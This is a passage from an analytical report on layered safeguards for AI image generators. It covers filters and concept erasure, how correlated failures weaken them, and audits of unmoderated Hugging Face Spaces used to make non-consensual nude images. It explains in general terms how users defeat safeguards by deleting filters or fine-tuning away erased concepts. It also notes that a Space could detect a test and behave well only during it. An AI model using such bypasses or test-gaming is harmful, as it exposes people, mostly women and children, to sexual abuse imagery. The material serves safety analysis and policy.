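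An extra layer can also let an operator relax another one. In the earlier example of a service that makes 10 million pictures a day, 10,000 were harmful, and a filter that caught 95 percent of them missed 500. If erasure first cut the number of harmful pictures to 2,000, the same filter would miss only 100. Or the operator could loosen the filter until it caught only 75 percent of harmful pictures. It would miss 500, as before, but block fewer harmless pictures.

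The drawbacks of each layer also add up. An operator who left the filter unchanged would still wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless pictures a day, and only about 2 percent of the flagged pictures would be harmful, down from 9 percent. If three filters each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block almost 3 percent. Erasure also damages pictures that no filter would have blocked.

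### When layers fail together

How much protection several layers provide depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose that each of three layers lets through 10 percent of forbidden requests. The share that gets past all three is

p₁ · p₂ · p₃

where p₁ is the share that gets past the first layer, p₂ is the share of those requests that also gets past the second, and p₃ is the share of the remainder that gets past the third. If the layers fail independently, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If the same requests defeat all three, p₂ and p₃ are both 1 and the result is 10 percent, no better than with one layer.

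Real systems probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that 1 percent of forbidden requests get past every layer, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. A layer that lets through 10 percent overall then fails on one-eleventh of the other requests. Three such layers together let through 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³, or about 1.07 percent, of forbidden requests.

| How the three layers fail | Forbidden requests that succeed | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
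|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Together on 1% of requests, otherwise independently | 1.07% | 278 |
| Always on the same requests | 10% | 29 |

A small shared weakness thus removes most of the benefit. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the success rate only from 1.07 to 1.01 percent. The operator would gain much more by learning what the requests that get past every layer have in common.

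Layers can share a weakness because they share training labels. A developer might use one classifier both to clean the training data and to check finished pictures. If the classifier misses a certain type of picture, the model learns to draw that type from the training data, and the classifier misses it again in the output. OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material, for example, detected a much smaller share of abusive pictures when the subjects had been tagged as Black. A developer who used a classifier with this bias for both tasks would protect Black children less at each stage.

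A shared text encoder creates a similar problem. Many erasure methods and some prompt filters work on the vectors the encoder produces, so unusual wording might get past both. An uploaded photograph can supply the concept without any suspicious text.

Layers also fail together when they enforce the same incomplete policy. If a company defines nudity as the exposure of certain body parts, neither its prompt filter nor its output filter will stop someone from editing a photo to remove a woman's hijab. In Images 2.5, OpenAI uses one safety reasoning model to check both the inputs and the finished picture. The finished picture gives the model new information, but the model may still repeat an error of judgment it made when checking the inputs.

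### Layers measured separately and together

Friedrich and colleagues' experiments with training data allow a rough test of whether two defenses work independently. With neither defense, 20.6 percent of pictures were unsafe. Filtering the training data alone lowered that rate to 0.81 times the baseline, and using the SafeCLIP text encoder alone lowered it to 0.63 times the baseline. If the two effects were independent, using both would give 0.81 × 0.63 × 20.6, or about 10.5 percent. The measured rate was 9.6 percent.

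This result is encouraging because the two safeguards worked together at least as well as independent safeguards would, perhaps because one changed the pictures the model learned from and the other changed how the model represented the prompt. But almost one picture in ten was still unsafe. The experiment also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas an attacker would look for prompts that defeat both safeguards.

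OpenAI's 2025 tests of the image generator in ChatGPT are less encouraging. The chat model's refusals stopped about a third of what the filters missed on prompts from outside testers, but only about one in 25 of the filters' misses in the real-world scenarios. The published figures don't show how the chat model performed by itself, so it may have missed the same requests as the filters or refused very little.

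An operator could settle this by running every layer on every test request, even those an earlier layer had blocked, and publishing which combinations failed. The results would show which layers add protection and which mostly add wrongful refusals.

### The same calculation after release

Suppose the three layers are an erased model, a prompt filter and an output filter, which fail independently and together let 0.1 percent of forbidden requests succeed on a hosted service. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone who runs the model can remove both filters, so the success rate rises to the erased model's 10 percent. Fine-tuning might then raise it to 50 percent, which is about the rate for nudity on FLUX.1-dev after relearning.

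| Situation | Forbidden requests that succeed | Attempts needed | Time at 4 seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers work | 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| The user removes both filters | 10% | 29 | 2 minutes |
| The user also fine-tunes the model | 50% | 5 | 20 seconds |

The times do not include the fine-tuning or any account limits on the hosted service. So if a developer tests the complete system before release and reports that 0.1 percent of requests succeed, an abuser can easily change that rate.

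### Four kinds of user

This calculation applies to someone who wants to defeat the safeguards. Most people who use an open model never try to, so the remaining layers matter more for them.

A casual user opens an app, or runs the developer's sample code, and leaves the settings alone. Every layer that the app's maker kept still works, and erasure is especially useful if the maker didn't add a filter. An ordinary filter can be a real obstacle for casual users who want forbidden pictures but lack the skill or patience to change the software.

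Someone who fine-tunes a model for an honest purpose, such as a retailer adapting it to a product catalog, may bring back an erased concept without noticing. But fine-tuning the generator doesn't change a separate output filter, so the filter can catch some of what the erasure no longer suppresses. This is a good reason for developers to supply both erasure and a filter. The fine-tuner still has to keep the filter and check that it works on the new model's pictures.

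A host that runs an open model for other people can rebuild nearly every safeguard that a company like OpenAI uses, including prompt checks, output checks and account limits. If it does, the model's release takes away little of the protection available to the host's customers.

A determined abuser can delete the filters and fine-tune the model, or download a version that someone else has already modified. At most, the technical layers slow this person down a little.

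| Layer | Casual user | Honest fine-tuner | Host and its customers | Determined abuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Fewer unsafe pictures | Part of the benefit may remain | Fewer unsafe pictures for filters to catch | Can add the missing concept by fine-tuning |
| Erasure | Works on ordinary prompts | May fail without warning | Reduces what filters must catch | Can undo it or use another model |
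| Prompt and output filters | Work if the app includes them | Work if the fine-tuner keeps them | Provide most of the protection | Deletes them |
| Account limits and reports | None on a private machine | None on a private machine | Work if the host keeps records | Avoids them by running the model privately |

### What hosts did in practice

The host is therefore the most important user to examine. In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied one such host, Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share models and datasets. By then the site had more than 2.9 million models. It also had 1.5 million Spaces, small web applications that let visitors run a model in their browser without installing it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes how the organization examined the Spaces' code, the models behind them and the requests people made.

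For the code review, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. A language model then searched the source code of those that produced images or video for moderation. It found evidence of output checks in 3 percent and no checks on prompts or uploaded pictures. The audit covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so about 15 had an output filter. Most of those relied on the safety checker CompVis supplied with Stable Diffusion in 2022.

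This method can't detect a safeguard inside a model's weights, so the researchers also tested what the models could do. They chose nine models that powered the image-editing Spaces Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, and gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person with a short, undisguised request to undress them. Seven produced the fake nude. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind.

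One request per model is a very small test, but it was enough to show that the seven models had no effective safeguard against the simplest form of abuse. It is weak evidence about the other two, which might have had a safeguard or might just have failed on that attempt.

The researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual, and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces generated nothing and always returned an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked some of its labels by hand.

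The report classified 73 percent of the requests as sexual. Of these, 83 percent were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the uploaded picture, and 95 percent of those people were women. The report found that 6.7 percent of the sexual requests targeted a minor, which would be about 53 requests, or 4.9 percent of the total. A technical note that AI Forensics published in August puts that share of the total at up to 4.5 percent. Recognizable public figures accounted for 3.6 percent of all requests, so erasing celebrities from a model would not have affected most requests.

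Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73 percent a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual content would attract more such requests. It could also be too high for image-editing Spaces in general, because someone who received an error might have reworded the request several times, and each version would count separately. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't say how many people made the requests. They also couldn't tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

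Despite these uncertainties, the experiment weakens the argument that safeguards are pointless because abusers will get around them. The people who submitted these requests had chosen a free website where they only needed to upload a picture and type a sentence. If the site had refused, some might have learned to run a model privately, but others would probably have given up.

### Whether Hugging Face could have done more

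Hugging Face's policy already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. In the Joint Economic Committee's July 30 letter to the company's chief executive, Senator Margaret Hassan cites *WIRED*'s account of the company's response. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

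This objection has some merit. Each Space runs its creator's code, and prompts and pictures don't all have to pass through a single point in a standard form. By contrast, a service like ChatGPT has only its own generator to protect.

AI Forensics replied with a different proposal. Its technical note on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), suggests automatically testing whether each Space can undress people in images. According to Hugging Face's metadata, 83 percent of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a framework that lets other software send requests to an app, so a program could test about 46 of them without a custom interface for each.

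Their test compares the picture that goes into a Space with the one that comes out. It flags a Space if two conditions hold:

- A face-recognition program finds that the faces in the two pictures are similar enough to belong to the same person.
- A second program detects sexual content in the output.

The comparison makes this check more specific than an ordinary nudity filter. It would pass a Space that draws naked strangers but fail one that undresses the person in an uploaded photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul built a working version and, in August 2026, found several Spaces that could undress people in uploaded photographs.

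They acknowledge that someone has to choose the threshold for facial similarity, and that a nudity detector can miss pictures that sexualize a clothed person. The test also misses a celebrity whose face comes from the model, because there is no input picture to compare. It can't establish consent either, so an operator who used the same comparison to check individual requests would also block adults who wanted to edit pictures of themselves.

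The proposal shows that Hugging Face had another option, which was to find Spaces with this ability and require their creators to add a filter or take the Spaces down. It doesn't refute the company's claim about filtering every request, because testing a Space is a different task. A creator could try to recognize the test and behave well only then, so the company would need to vary and repeat the test.

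France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, soon referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's online reporting service and the country's media regulator (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

### Sites that distribute modified models

Spaces run models for visitors, but Hugging Face also distributes model files that people can run elsewhere, and these are harder to remove effectively. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 models designed to recreate real people to Hugging Face after Civitai, another site for sharing image models, banned them. After reporters sent Hugging Face links to some of the models it hosted, the company removed some but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to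 make deepfake porn*.

A site could look for such models automatically, but an obvious test, generating pictures and checking them, may be illegal if the model makes child sexual abuse material. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes looking for signs of abusive fine-tuning without producing any pictures. Its framework combines evidence including the model's parameters, its text embeddings and the paths that generation follows. This would suit a site that receives thousands of uploads, but the paper leaves controlled experiments to future work, so the framework's accuracy is unknown.

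Removing a model from a popular site can make it harder for new users to find, though copies that people have already downloaded will remain. This matters because some people want abusive pictures but can't make the model themselves.

### What developers ask of the people who run their models

Developers of open models can supply filters and ask others to use them, but they depend on whoever runs the model to apply them. On its page for FLUX.2 klein, NVIDIA asks users to add content filtering and monitoring. Black Forest Labs' 2025 license for the open-weight FLUX.1 Kontext requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or manual review.

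A license like this gives a developer grounds to act against a business that ignores it. It helps much less against an anonymous user with a private copy, whom the developer may never identify. The AI Forensics audit suggests that requests and platform policies are also weak when nobody checks compliance. The audit covered Spaces running many different models, so it doesn't show how often people violated any particular license.

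Casper and colleagues explain that responsibility is often unclear because an open model may pass through several people who modify and redistribute it, sometimes in different countries. One developer might train the model, another might fine-tune it, a third might put it in a Hugging Face Space, and Hugging Face might supply the computers. Each could reasonably expect someone else to add the filter.

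A large host is better placed to enforce the rules because it controls what appears on its site. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company has unevenly enforced its policy on language models built for cyberattacks, removing one such model but leaving up others by the same creator. The article also notes NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face. NVIDIA, which asks people to filter FLUX's output, therefore also has influence over one of the main sites where they run it.

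### How much harm a new release adds

Supporters of open release argue that we should judge a model by its marginal harm, the harm that would not have occurred without the release. Models that can produce abusive pictures already circulate, and if abusers have them, one more may change little. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to depict particular people, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 percent of the variants targeted women.

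Suppose that 10,000 people make abusive pictures with older models. After a new model is released, 2,000 of them switch to it and 500 other people start making such pictures with it. The new model's effect includes the abuse by the 500 newcomers and any increase in realism or volume among the 2,000 who switched. Attributing to the model everything its 2,500 abusive users do would exaggerate its effect, because 2,000 of them were already making abusive pictures.

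Download counts can't separate these groups, but they show how far one person's work can spread. The 35,000 variants were downloaded 15 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. Some downloads may be repeats, and not every download leads to an abusive picture.

Newer models produce better pictures, but a comparison with older tools also has to consider the skill and effort each requires. With an older model such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, someone who wanted pictures of a private individual usually had to gather several photographs and fine-tune the model. The Spaces that AI Forensics tested needed one photograph and one sentence. This could greatly increase the number of people able to abuse someone, even if experts could already make equally convincing pictures.

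Critics of release stress that nobody can reverse it. A developer may be right that its model adds little harm today, but someone could later find a better way to fine-tune it, and every existing copy would be vulnerable. Each release also makes it easier for the next developer to argue that its model adds little to the harm existing models can already do. If every developer compares its model only with the latest one available, the total increase in harm can be large even though each step looks small.

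Releasing a model's weights also has benefits. Casper and colleagues emphasize open research and wider control over the technology. Research on image safeguards is a good example, because most of the experiments on erasure depended on access to the weights of Stable Diffusion or FLUX. Outsiders could not have discovered how easily fine-tuning undoes ESD if they had only been able to send prompts to a private service.

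Safeguards matter most on a model that is much better than the unprotected alternatives, but releasing such a model also carries more risk. A developer contradicts itself if it promotes a model as a major advance but assumes that abusers will gain nothing from it.

Casper and colleagues recommend studying staged deployment, in which a developer offers limited access to a model before releasing its weights. For an image generator, this might mean first hosting it with logs and filters to see what people try to make. The developer could then change the training data, edit the weights or decide not to release them. A hosted trial can't show what people will do once they can remove the filters and fine-tune the model, so the developer would have to test that separately before releasing the weights, which can't be undone.

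### Legal duties

The European Union has come closest to requiring several layers of defense by law. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a change to the AI Act that bans systems designed to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such content, and it applies both to the companies that develop these systems and to people who use them to make intimate images of others without consent. The ban was due to take effect on December 2, 2026, subject to formal adoption by the Council of the EU.

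For open models, much depends on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. A filter that users can delete might qualify because it protects people who keep the default settings, or it might be judged inadequate because it doesn't stop people who remove it. Stan is also concerned that a ban aimed at "nudify" apps could miss general-purpose editing tools on Hugging Face that do the same thing.

An earlier EU directive, from 2024, concerns the people who make and share the pictures. It requires member states to criminalize producing or altering material so that it appears to show someone in sexually explicit activities and making it public without consent. The offense doesn't cover someone who makes such a picture but keeps it private. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and makes it a crime to create or request an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent.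 In 2025 the UK government also proposed an offense of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material, which would cover people who publish models modified for that purpose.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. This duty applies to published images, not to the models that made them, so a victim could have a picture removed from a social network while the Space that produced it stayed online. In the letter to Hugging Face, Hassan asked how such a victim could report a Space or a model, and how many such tools the company had removed.
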